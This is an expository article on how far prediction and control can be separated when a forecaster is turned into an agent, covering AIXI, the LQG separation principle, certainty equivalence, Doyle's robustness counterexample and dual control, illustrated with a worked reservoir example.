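# How separable are prediction and control when a forecaster is turned into an agent?

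## Forecasters, agents and the argument that one is nearly the other

A forecaster is a system that uses past observations to give probabilities for future ones. An agent is a system whose chosen actions change what it observes next, and people judge it by the outcomes. Engineers often build agents out of forecasters. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how developers usually first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet, then train it further to use tools and carry out tasks. Roboticists do something similar when they train a network to predict video and then use its predictions to move a robot arm.

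A natural view is that a forecaster needs little added to it to become an agent. A system that can predict what will happen can presumably also predict what would happen if it took each available action, and then it only has to choose one. There is research on each step of this argument, much of it from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft and chemical plants by feedback. "Control" here means steering a system, not human oversight of AI.

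### A weather forecaster and a dam operator

A weather forecaster reads barometers, satellite images and rain gauges and announces a 70% chance of heavy rain tomorrow. The exact condition of the atmosphere is the hidden state, which no set of instruments measures completely. The readings are observations, which give partial and noisy information about that state. The forecaster supplies p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of the next observation given the ones so far. Tomorrow the forecaster will see whether it rained, but the forecast will not have affected the rain. Engineers call this arrangement open loop because the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs.

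A dam operator sets a gate every morning. The next morning's water level depends on both the rain and the gate setting. This is a closed loop, because the operator's choices affect the readings they later receive.

Suppose an engineer trains a forecaster on twenty years of reservoir levels to help the operator. It may predict tomorrow's level very well, but it has no input for a proposed action, such as keeping the gate shut. It has learned how levels move given whatever operators usually did; in Zhu's terms, it averages over the actions in its data. A world model takes the action as an input and predicts p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to now and aₜ is the action under consideration. Researchers also use "world model" for many other things, but this is the sense that matters for steering.

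The model also needs initial probabilities, since the operator cannot see everything that feeds the reservoir. Suppose the snowpack above the dam is equally likely to be heavy or light. A heavy pack has a one-in-five chance of melting to a light one on a warm day, so after one such day the probability of a heavy pack drops to 40%. Then the stream gauge reads high, which happens 80% of the time under a heavy pack and 30% of the time under a light one. Bayes' rule now gives the probability of a heavy pack as (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 64%. The distribution of 64% heavy and 36% light is the operator's belief state, meaning the probabilities over the hidden state given everything the operator has observed and done so far. Past actions are included because they affect what an observation implies. If the operator had opened a sluice upstream of the gauge that morning, the high reading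 would have been weaker evidence of a heavy pack.

The operator still has to choose an action. A policy is any rule that maps what the operator has observed to an action, such as "open the gate when the level passes 40 metres". A planner is a procedure that compares the predicted results of candidate actions and picks the best by some objective. The following example uses invented figures for the coming week and two possible owners of the dam, a flood authority and an irrigation company. Both owners subtract one point for every percent of the reservoir left empty. For an overflow, the flood authority subtracts 500 points and the irrigation company subtracts 50.

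| Gate | Chance of overflow | Level at week's end | Expected loss, flood authority | Expected loss, irrigation company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut | 20% | 90% full | 110 | 20 |
| Half open | 5% | 75% full | 50 | 27.5 |
| Fully open | 1% | 50% full | 55 | 50.5 |

The authority opens the gate halfway and the company keeps it shut, though both use the same predictions. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this difference by calling the world model descriptive and the planner normative. They point out that a weather emulator (a learned imitation of a weather simulation) can run long what-if scenarios and still contain nothing that makes choices. They also warn that anyone who does not separate the two roles will find it hard to tell whether a failure came from the predictions or the objective.

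### Four premises

The case for easy conversion has a clean mathematical version. Decision theory, as Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, observed, tells an agent how to act if it knows the true probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight, tells a predictor how to learn probabilities it does not know. It does so only where the predictor cannot influence what it predicts, and Hutter's example of such a case is weather forecasting. Hutter's move was to extend Solomonoff's predictor so that it takes actions as inputs, and to put it where decision theory wants the true probabilities. The resulting agent, now usually called AIXI, takes the first action a₁ that achieves

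max over a₁, Σ over o₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over oₘ of (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(o₁…oₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The r's are rewards that arrive with the observations, m is the agent's lifespan and ξ is the predictor. The formula omits the past history, on which everything depends, for brevity. The calculation alternates between averaging over what the agent might see and taking the maximum over what it might do, until the end of the agent's lifespan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the construction in current vocabulary, with the predictive mixture over environments serving as a "world model" for planning. As the formula is written, everything except ξ looks like routine calculation.

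AIXI is an ideal that no computer can run. To carry the same reasoning over to real forecasters, one needs four premises.

1. Accurate forecasts of observed data yield accurate forecasts of what one's own actions would cause.
2. Acting on the best estimate of the hidden state loses nothing, and the estimate needed is the same whatever the goal.
3. Once the consequences are predicted, choosing among them is a cheap, generic search.
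4. A goal can be attached from outside, without retraining the forecaster.

If all four hold, the engineer at the dam only has to wire up the gate, add a search routine, and write down what the owner wants.

The first premise is a stronger claim than it seems. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, borrows Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question about P(y | x), and a good forecaster can answer it. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about P(y | do(x)), where the person asking sets x by intervening. Premise 1 is that skill at the first kind of question brings skill at the second. Hutter proved only that ξ converges on the truth along the sequence of actions and observations that actually occurs. The proof gives no guarantee for other sequences, but the maximum in the formula ranges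 over those too. Hutter still expected the agent's choices to be right, because pure prediction has a similar gap and good error bounds hold there anyway.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a way to build an agent without a planner, in which the model predicts what a capable agent would do next and the system does that. This method also relies on premise 1, because a forecast of someone's action now causes an action. The most direct test of the premise is therefore to see what happens when a system uses predicted actions as its own.

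Premise 2 combines two claims, and control theory is most useful for assessing the first. Under certain conditions, it is provably optimal to act as if the best estimate were true, a property called certainty equivalence. The operator would plan as though the snowpack were exactly as large as the best guess. This becomes more complicated when an action changes how much the operator will know later, as a trial release might show how fast the riverbed drains. The second claim is that the flood authority and the irrigation company can share one estimate. Testing it requires asking which errors in a model matter for control and whether they are the same for every goal.

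The "generic" half of premise 3 is easier to support than the "cheap" half. Hutter offers one formula, AIXI, for poker, auctions and driving a car. Robotics also has a standard recipe that serves many tasks. Zhu describes planners that search for a good sequence of actions, carry out only the first, take a new observation and plan again, so that feedback corrects some of the prediction error. The AIXI formula doesn't show whether planning is "cheap". Hutter's computable substitute, built to beat any agent limited to time t and space l, needs computation time of the order t · 2ˡ, but that figure covers prediction and choice together. A fairer test of premise 3 would give the planner a perfect forecaster, leave the forecaster's computation out of the count, and see how hard choosing remains.

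Premise 4 is intuitive. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The same facts about air currents and battery life apply to both flights. *Math for AI safety* also describes a rival picture from theoretical neuroscience, in which updating beliefs and choosing actions both minimise a single quantity, free energy, and the goal is a probability distribution, the same sort of object as a belief. Knowledge and goals are harder to tell apart in this picture, although the world model and the goal distribution are still separate ingredients. Experiments can test the premise by giving one learned world model several tasks. If a goal can be attached, it can presumably also be left off, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases a safety proposal on keeping an AI a pure forecaster.

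All of this runs from forecaster to agent. In the opposite direction there is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that its policy alone pins down the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition of true probability P, the error is at most

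√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

So if an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one on chains of up to 51 sub-goals, anyone who can query it with goals of their choosing can estimate the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within about 0.11. At 501 sub-goals, the margin shrinks to about 0.03. The proof requires a finite environment that the agent observes fully, which rules out hidden variables such as snowpack, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent also needs some foresight, because one that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not encode a world model. Within those limits, a broadly competent agent must have the knowledge that such a model holds. The theorem leaves open how much of the agent consists of that knowledge, which is what the four premises are about.

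### Three senses of separable

Whether prediction and control are separable depends on what "separable" means, and it is easy to prove one kind of separability and then rely on another.

Control theorists usually define separability in terms of optimality. Suppose one team builds the best possible estimator of the reservoir's hidden state without knowing the owner's objective, and another builds the best possible gate controller on the assumption that it will see the state perfectly. The problem is separable in optimality if the two parts together perform as well as the best system a single team could have designed whole. A theorem that proves this is called a separation principle. The definition requires an exact match and assumes that both teams already know how the dam works.

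Most machine learning starts without that knowledge, so the question becomes whether a model trained before the goal is specified can be as useful as one trained with the goal in view. Oh presents training the model first as a main attraction of world models, because an agent that has learned how its surroundings respond to actions needs only a new reward function for each later task. Chu and colleagues note that, in practice, systems that learn from reward with the help of a world model typically train the model and the policy together, even though their roles stay distinct. Finding two distinct parts in a finished system therefore doesn't prove that they could have been learned separately.

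The last sense is how much extra data, training and computation the conversion takes. Learning to choose actions may take more resources than learning to forecast images, even though actions make up far less of the raw signal. In one of Zhu's comparisons, an action for a robot arm may be seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the grip, while a single camera image can run to hundreds of thousands of pixel values. But video is abundant, whereas recordings that include the robot's actions are scarce and expensive to collect. Chu and colleagues list what good closed-loop performance requires beyond an accurate model: exploration, a specified reward, safety and search. Any of these could add a little work or account for most of it.

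Theorems can settle the question of optimality, but questions about learning and the resources required need experiments, and the available experiments test different premises. With learned world models, the forecaster trains on recorded experience, and a planner then uses it to choose actions that the recordings may not contain. This tests premises 1, 3 and 4. Betting on forecasts barely tests premise 1, because a small stake has little effect on the event. It tests premises 2 and 3 by showing whether good probabilities lead to good decisions about what to back and how much to stake. Running language models as agents tests all four premises at once, over tasks long enough for a model's early mistakes to become part of what it has to predict from.

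## When estimation and control can be designed apart

Premise 2 was that an agent can act on its best estimate of the hidden state without performing any worse, and that the same estimate works for every goal. Control theorists have proved both parts for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, the standard example of problems that are separable in optimality.

### The LQG problem and its solution

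The name lists the assumptions. The state changes linearly, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v,  cost per step = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x is the hidden state, x′ is the state one step later, u is the control and y is the sensor reading. The noise terms w and v are independent of each other and across time steps. The designer knows the matrices A, B and C and the variances of the noise, and the controller has a record of all past readings and controls.

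For the reservoir, let x be the water's height above its target, u the change in height the operator makes with the gate, w the unforeseen inflow, and y a gauge reading with error v. To keep the arithmetic simple, all coefficients and both noise variances are 1. The next day's height is then x′ = x + u + w, and the reading is y = x + v. The daily penalty is x² + u², because the owner dislikes deviations from the target and large gate moves equally.

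In Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, the solution takes one line:

uₜ = Kₜ · E(xₜ | y₀, …, yₜ)

The matrix Kₜ is the gain that would be optimal if the controller could observe the state directly. The expectation is the best estimate of the state from the readings so far, and a Kalman filter computes it. The filter carries the last estimate forward through the model, compares the predicted reading with the real one, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference.

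In the reservoir example, the filter's gain settles at 0.618 and the controller's at −0.618. The controller's gain is negative because it pushes the water back towards the target. Suppose the operator estimates that the water is 2 units too high. The operator lowers it by 0.618 × 2 = 1.236, and the filter predicts a level of 0.764 for the next morning. The gauge then reads 1.5, which is 0.736 more than predicted. The filter adds 61.8% of that difference to its prediction, giving a new estimate of 1.219, so the operator next lowers the water by 0.753.

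The filter could only predict 0.764 because its model takes the gate move as an input, as a world model does.

### Why the cost splits in two

The course notes *ECSE 506* include a proof for the known-state case that needs only algebra, and credit it to Karl Åström's 1970 textbook. For the reservoir it starts from an identity:

x² + u² + P(x + u)² = Px² + (1 + P)(u + kx)²

This is true for every x and u if P² = P + 1 and k = P/(1 + P), which gives P = 1.618 and k = 0.618. Rewriting the left side as a multiple of x² plus a perfect square is called completing the square. Px² is the total penalty, now and later, for starting a day at level x.

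The unforeseen inflow w has variance 1, so it adds P to the average price of the next day's starting level. Now add up the identity over many days. Each day's closing price is the next day's opening price, so these terms cancel, and what remains is

average daily cost = 1.618 + 2.618 × average of (u + 0.618x)²

This holds for any gate policy that keeps the level from drifting without limit. An operator who can see x makes the square zero by choosing u = −0.618x, which gives a loss of 1.618 a day.

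An operator who can't see x has an estimate x̂ with an error e, so that x = x̂ + e. The error is uncorrelated with anything the operator can work out from the readings, because otherwise the operator could use the correlation to improve the estimate. The cross terms therefore average to zero, and since 2.618 × 0.618² = 1,

average daily cost = 1.618 + 2.618 × average of (u + 0.618x̂)² + average of e²

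The operator can make the middle term zero by setting u = −0.618x̂, which is the known-state rule with the estimate in place of the state. This choice is optimal if the gate does not affect the last term.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 6* (2015) states as a lemma that in this setting past controls do not affect the current estimation error, whatever the policy. This holds because the operator knows every gate move and can subtract its effect from the gauge readings. The subtraction leaves the readings that would have come in if nobody had touched the gate, and these are the same under every policy. If the operator drains an extra metre, the true level and the estimate both fall by a metre, so the gap between them does not change.

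After the morning reading, the error has variance s. Overnight the inflow raises it to s + 1, and the next reading, from a gauge with variance 1, lowers it to (s + 1)/(s + 2). The variance settles where s = (s + 1)/(s + 2), which gives s = 0.618. The total is therefore 1.618 + 0.618 = 2.236 a day, where the second number is due to not knowing the state.

If the gauge has error variance V instead of 1, the price of not knowing becomes (√(1 + 4V) − 1)/2, and the rest of the cost stays put:

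| Gauge error variance | Filter gain | Controller gain | Cost with state known | Added cost of estimation error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0 | 1.618 |
| 0.25 | 0.828 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.207 | 1.825 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 2.236 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1 | 2.618 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 2 | 3.618 |

An operator with a terrible gauge should respond to a given estimate exactly as strongly as one with a perfect gauge. The operator doesn't need to be more cautious when the estimate is poor, because the filter already limits how much a bad gauge's readings change the estimate.

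The same independence holds in the other direction. If the owner starts to mind gate moves six times as much, the controller's gain falls to 0.333 and the filter doesn't change. According to the Stanford slides, the controller's gain does not depend on the sensor or the noise, and the filter's gain does not depend on the cost or on how the control input enters the system. So two owners with different quadratic costs can share one estimator, which is the second claim in premise 2.

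Owners with different goals may still disagree about what the estimator is worth. An owner who penalizes each squared unit of deviation by four points instead of one also loses four times as many points to the same estimation error, and so has more reason to buy a better gauge. The separation theorem covers the design of the filter and the controller for a given sensor, but choosing the sensor still requires knowing the goal.

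### Three strengths of separation

LQG has the strongest form of separation, certainty equivalence, in which it is optimal to act as if the best estimate were the truth. This property is hard to define precisely. *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) shows that replacing every random quantity in a problem with its mean, then solving the problem, can give different answers depending on how the problem is written. For example, a quantity equally likely to be 1 or 9 has a mean of 5. If the same quantity is written as the square of a variable equally likely to be 1 or 3, replacing that variable with its mean gives 2² = 4.

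Their definition avoids this. For each way the uncertainty might resolve, it takes the action that would be best with full foresight, then averages those actions given what the controller has observed. A problem is certainty equivalent if this average is the optimal action, and they proved that LQG qualifies. Quadratic costs help because they make the best action a linear function of the unknowns, so averaging the best actions gives the same result as finding the best action for the average values of the unknowns.

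In a weaker form of separation, the action depends on the data only through the mean of the estimate. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) defines separation in general this way, with certainty equivalence as a special case. The reservoir shows the difference. Suppose each unit of water above the target carries a penalty of 19 points, each unit below it carries a penalty of 1, and gate moves carry none. The operator should then aim low enough that tomorrow's level has only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the target.

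With a perfect gauge, only tomorrow's inflow is uncertain, and the optimal aim is 1.645 units below the target. A gauge whose error has variance 1 makes tomorrow's level less certain, so the optimal aim drops to 2.09 units below. The action is u = −x̂ − 2.09, so the operator still needs only the mean x̂ from the day's data. But certainty equivalence fails, because an operator who put x̂ into the perfect-gauge rule would exceed the target on almost one day in ten, twice as often as is optimal. The controller's designer therefore has to know how good the estimator is, though a single number, fixed in advance, is enough.

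The weakest form holds for any problem of this kind with a known model. The full belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing an action. One can therefore treat the belief b as if it were a fully visible state and plan over it:

V(b) = min over u of [ expected cost now, given b and u + expected V(b′) ]

V(b) is the lowest expected cost from belief b onwards, and b′ is the belief the agent will hold after acting and seeing the next observation. One team can still build the estimator without knowing the goal, since Bayes' rule does not involve one. But the planner must predict how its own beliefs will change, and the action u may affect more than the mean of b′. The effect of an action on later uncertainty is called the dual effect, and it is absent in LQG.

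The mean alone can be misleading in such problems. If the snowpack above the dam is equally likely to be heavy or light, its mean is a medium snowpack, which the operator can rule out. A gate plan that suits a medium pack might flood the valley if the pack is heavy and waste water if it is light.

This weakest kind of separation does little to reduce the work. In LQG the belief is a mean and a covariance, and engineers can compute the covariance before any data arrive. Derpich and Yüksel point out that outside LQG, the belief is usually a distribution that no finite list of numbers can describe exactly. Even when a short list is enough, the problem may not be much easier. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a system with one unknown constant and a belief of two numbers, and the equation for V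 still generally has no closed-form solution.

### From economics to a repaired proof

Economists found certainty equivalence before engineers did. According to *ECSE 506*, Henri Theil showed a version in 1954, Herbert Simon coined the term in 1956 for a static problem, and in 1957 Theil proved what is essentially the known-state half of the LQG result. Engineers started with estimation, through Norbert Wiener's work on extracting signals from noise and Kalman's recursive version of it. In the history *Filtering and Stochastic Control* (1996), Mitter writes that Florentin, Joseph and Kushner solved special cases of the combined estimation and control problem, and that Murray Wonham gave the "definitive treatment" in 1968.

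Wonham's theorem was not limited to quadratic costs, so it also applied to problems like the lopsided reservoir, where the mean is enough but certainty equivalence fails. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, single out one of its many technical conditions as a serious restriction. The sensor matrix had to be square and safely invertible, which requires as many independent measurements as state variables, and most problems that need a filter have fewer.

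The same paper describes a common mistake in the early literature. Authors completed the square, reached the term for the estimation error, and assumed without further argument that the control could not affect it. The subtraction argument does not fully justify this assumption in continuous time, because the controller can be a nonlinear function of the readings. The signals in the loop are then no longer Gaussian, and a proof must rule out that a nonlinear controller could extract more information from the sensor than the Kalman filter does. One popular textbook proved the result for linear controllers and then asserted that it held "without qualification".

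The reservoir avoids the problem because its operator acts once a day. Each morning's gate setting depends only on readings already taken, so one can prove, one day at a time, that subtracting the gate's effect recovers the readings there would have been without control. In continuous time, the control and the readings affect each other without delay. Several textbooks tried to derive the continuous-time result by shrinking the time step to zero. Georgiou and Lindquist show that this argument is circular unless one has already proved that the control does not change the available information.

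One way to repair the early proofs of separation is to allow only controllers for which the equations of the feedback loop have exactly one solution for every possible path of the noise, with the present never depending on the future. For these controllers, the loop provably creates no new information, and separation follows. The proof also covers noise that arrives in sudden jumps, with the conditional mean replacing the Kalman estimate. However, it excludes controllers that meet the condition with probability one but not on every path, and the condition is often hard to check. An older and more technical argument proves the standard result for ordinary Gaussian noise without this restriction, so the result was correct even though the early proofs did not establish it.

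### Two optimal halves and a fragile loop

All of these proofs assume that the model is exact. The known-state controller can tolerate a good deal of model error. In the standard continuous-time setting, it keeps the system stable even if the actuator is only half as strong as the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no tolerance for error is guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

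The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control and one sensor. Doyle combined the optimal controller with the optimal filter, then let the actuator's true strength differ slightly from its value in the filter's model. The example has two free parameters, the weight the cost function puts on deviations and the strength of the disturbances. With both at 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is about 8% weaker or 6% stronger than in the model. With both at 100, an actuator 1% stronger is enough to make the loop unstable, and raising the parameters further makes the tolerance arbitrarily small.

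The lemma about estimation error explains what goes wrong. The filter subtracts the effect that the model predicts the control will have. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, part of the effect remains, and the filter processes it as new information about the state. The estimation error then depends on the control, which itself depends on the estimate. The two can amplify each other even when the filter and the controller are each designed correctly for their own problem.

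Doyle showed that optimality doesn't guarantee a robust LQG loop, but some loops are robust, so engineers have to test each design separately. The reservoir loop, with both gains at 0.618, stays stable as long as the gate's real effect is less than six times the modelled one. The known-state controller on its own would fail at a little over three times, so the filter happens to help here.

As a remedy, Doyle proposed investigating filters designed for more noise than is really there. Such a filter is less accurate if the model is exact, but can be much safer if it is not. Its designer has to consider the control loop it will be used in, which the separation principle was supposed to make unnecessary. For a forecaster turned into an agent, this matters more than the theorem's technical conditions, since a learned model is never exact. The forecaster that predicts best may therefore be the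 wrong one to build on.

### Which assumptions do the work

Of the assumptions in LQG, Gaussian noise matters least. In discrete time, estimation and control can still be designed separately under other kinds of noise. The controller gain stays the same, and only the filter gets harder. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, computing the conditional mean may then be very difficult, so engineers commonly use a Kalman filter anyway. The resulting controller is still the best among those that respond linearly to the data.

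Certainty equivalence holds because the cost is quadratic. When the cost is lopsided, the reservoir operator needs a safety margin that depends on the quality of the gauge, but the mean is still a sufficient summary of the readings. Many real objectives are lopsided, including the flood authority's, and the first claim in premise 2 is false as stated for them.

When the dynamics are linear, an estimator can subtract the control's effect without knowing the state. In a nonlinear system, the same control has different effects in different states, so an error in the estimate causes an error in the subtraction. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (Engelsman and Klein, 2026) examined this in simulated flights of a quadrotor drone at up to 57.6 km/h. A controller that took account of the quality of its estimates followed movements over a 39% wider range of frequencies than a certainty-equivalent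 one, and had stability margins up to 55% larger. Engineers still use certainty equivalence for such vehicles, usually assuming that estimation errors are small or die out much faster than the vehicle moves. That assumption is reasonable in gentle flight but fails in sharp manoeuvres.

Whether estimation and control can be designed apart depends on the sensor as well as the dynamics. The reservoir's gauge is equally accurate at every water level, so the operator can't get better readings by changing the level. Suppose instead that the gauge becomes noisier as the water rises. The dynamics are still linear and the cost still quadratic, but the gate now affects how accurately the operator can measure the level tomorrow. The operator may then have a reason to lower the water just to get better readings, whatever the target level. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value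 in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) treats this case and notes that a nonlinear sensor can have the same effect.

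## When acting changes what can be learned

An operator who lowers the reservoir to get a clearer gauge reading is using the gate partly as a measuring instrument. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced the name dual control for problems like this, in which a controller must weigh steering now against learning for later. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2008) calls these two jobs action and probing and notes that they generally conflict. A probe is an action that an agent takes because of what it will reveal, despite a worse immediate result.

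Probing makes sense only where actions have a dual effect, changing the agent's later uncertainty as well as the state of the system. *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) distinguishes passively adaptive controllers, which update their estimates from whatever data arrive, from actively adaptive ones, which also take into account how their actions will affect future data.

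Both controllers can use the same forecaster, and the planner does the extra calculation. The equation for V(b) and the formula for AIXI already include that calculation, so an ideal planner would probe whenever probing was worthwhile, without needing curiosity as a separate goal. The practical question is how much an agent loses if it skips the calculation and acts on its best estimate.

### A probe that pays for itself

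Wang and colleagues study y = θu + e, a very small model that still has a dual effect. Suppose the operator can release u more units of water than usual each day, or fewer if u is negative, and nobody knows whether the farms downstream would benefit. Each extra unit changes the farms' daily income by θ. The operator observes y, the total change θu plus noise e with variance 1. Large changes to the release are expensive in either direction, so in suitable units the best choice is u = θ and any other choice loses (u − θ)². The operator's initial belief about θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

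When the belief has mean m and variance P, the expected loss today is (u − m)² + P, which is lowest at u = m. After the operator sees y, the variance falls to P/(1 + Pu²). The operator therefore learns more about θ from a larger release in either direction, and nothing from a release of zero, because y is then pure noise.

An operator who acts on the estimate chooses u = 0, learns nothing, and still has an estimate of 0 the next morning. The expected loss stays at 1 a day, or 10 over ten days. If the operator instead releases 1.41 units on the first day, that day's expected loss is 2 + 1 = 3, but the variance falls to 1/3. Even if the operator learned nothing more, acting on the new estimate for the other nine days would add an expected loss of 9 × 1/3 = 3. The total is at most 6, and in practice somewhat less, because the new estimate is almost never exactly zero and later releases are informative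 too.

If the agent probes only on the first of N days, the same reasoning bounds the total by u² + 1 + (N − 1)/(1 + u²). The table gives the probe that minimizes this bound.

| Days | Total loss, acting on the estimate | First-day probe | Total loss with the probe, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | none | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.41 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.99 | 19.9 |

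Over two days, probing is not worthwhile, because only one day remains to use what the probe reveals. Over longer periods, the loss without probing grows in proportion to time, while the bound on the loss with a probe is 2√(N − 1), which grows only with the square root of time.

The operator is stuck only because the estimate is exactly 0. With an initial estimate of 0.1, acting on it reveals a little about θ, the estimate changes, and the next release is typically larger. The expected square of the estimate roughly doubles each day while it is small, so this operator slowly gets unstuck without trying to learn. A nonzero estimate also makes probing worthwhile sooner. If the estimate is 0.5 and two days remain, the best first release is about 0.80, which lowers the expected total from 1.80 to 1.70.

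Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less. Suppose the water is 2 units too high, the operator estimates the gate's strength at 1 with variance 1, and only tomorrow's squared deviation counts. If the operator treats the estimate as exact and moves the gate by −2, the expected loss is 4, because the move multiplies any error in the estimate by 2. A move of −1 has an expected loss of 2, the lowest possible. Control theorists call this caution, and the title of Bar-Shalom and Tse's later paper, *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), pairs it with probing. Uncertainty about the gate can thus be a reason both for a smaller move, to limit the immediate loss, and for a larger one, to learn the gate's strength.

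### When acting on the estimate is still optimal

Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 theorem was meant to settle when a controller can ignore the effect of its actions on what it can learn. It covers linear dynamics and quadratic costs, as in LQG, but allows any sensor. They stated that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect, meaning that the covariance of the estimation error after each reading does not depend on past controls.

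The "if" half is correct, but nearly fifty years later Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in the proof of the "only if" half. In that proof, Bar-Shalom and Tse assumed that the certainty-equivalent action is optimal for every penalty R the owner might put on gate moves. If that action also affected later estimation error, the error would have to be lowest at the certainty-equivalent action for every R. They ruled this out, arguing that the certainty-equivalent action varies with R and the estimation error does not. But when the estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every R, so the estimation error can be lowest at that action for every R.

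In Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample, the control has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence is still optimal. The sensor gives no information on the first day, and on the second it shows only whether the state is above or below zero, like a reservoir gauge that shows only whether the water is above its target. The first estimate is zero, so a certainty-equivalent operator leaves the gate alone, which also happens to be the best action for learning. When the water is equally likely to be above or below the target, the reading cuts the variance to 36% of what it was. If the operator had first raised the water by several metres, the water would almost certainly have been above the target, and the reading would have revealed almost nothing.

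Derpich and Yüksel also replaced the original condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse required the estimation error to be the same under any sequence of controls. Derpich and Yüksel require this only within a set of policies that includes the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, a sensor is exact when the state is within a certain range and noisy when it is outside. The optimal controller always keeps the state within that range, so its measurements are always exact.

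Other cases come from networked control, where an encoder compresses the sensor's data before sending it to the controller. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) shows that controls in such a loop can affect the estimation error, but certainty equivalence is still optimal if the designer can choose any encoder and any controller. It can be suboptimal when the designer's options are limited, for example if the controller has to commit to a sequence of controls between updates.

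In October 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed a condition on the expected future cost instead of the estimation error. An agent has no reason to probe if its action leaves that cost unchanged, even if the action does change its uncertainty. Let J(m, P) be the expected future cost when the belief about θ has mean m and variance P. For the model y = θu + e, they proved that the action never changes the expected value of J exactly when

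∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, with the variance in place of time. Under mild conditions, its solutions are the functions J that equal the cost the agent would face if it knew θ, averaged over its current belief. An agent with such a J expects to do no worse than if it knew θ, so information has no value to it.

One example is J = m² + λP. The average of θ² under the belief is m² + P, so when λ = 1, information is worthless and acting on the estimate is optimal. When λ = 2, uncertainty adds more to J, and the best action is larger in magnitude than the estimate. When λ = 0.5, the best action is smaller, as if information did harm. This cannot happen if J is the true optimal cost, because an optimal agent can always ignore what it learns, but it can happen with the approximations engineers use instead.

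The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two days left in the water-release problem, the future cost is P, but it would be zero if the operator knew θ, so information has value. Yet if the estimate is 0, the best release is still 0, because any probe would add more cost than it removes. The result also covers only one decision at a time, and checking the condition requires J, which is usually the hard part to compute, so the result is more useful for explaining why an agent should probe than for avoiding the work of planning.

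### Sensors that depend on the action

In the water-release problem the unknown was a fixed property of the system, but a dual effect can also arise when the model is fully known and only the state is uncertain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* describes a sensor whose noise has variance 1 + x², so readings get worse as the state x moves away from zero. The agent's action sets the mean of its prediction for the next state, but the variance of that prediction is 2 whatever it does. If the agent stays at 0, the noise variance is 1, and the reading gives ½ ln 3, or 0.55 nats, of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and reduces the state variance to 0.67. If it moves to 2, the noise variance is 5, and the reading gives ½ ln 1.4, or 0.17 nats, and reduces the state variance to 1.43.

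These figures are approximate because they use the noise at the predicted position, and the actual state could be far from it. If the sensor's noise were constant, both actions would provide the same information. Whether steering and learning conflict depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is to be near 0, both call for similar actions. If the goal is to be at 2, the agent has to accept less accurate readings to get there, and may do better to take a clear reading first.

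The conflict can be sharper when the control affects the measurement. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies sensors whose reading is the state multiplied by C₀ + C₁u, plus noise, where u is the control. Suppose C₀ is zero, as with a meter that works only while the gate is moving. If the first estimate is 0, the standard LQG controller doesn't move the gate, so the reading is pure noise and the estimate stays at 0 however far the real state drifts. Starting from a random estimate may prevent this.

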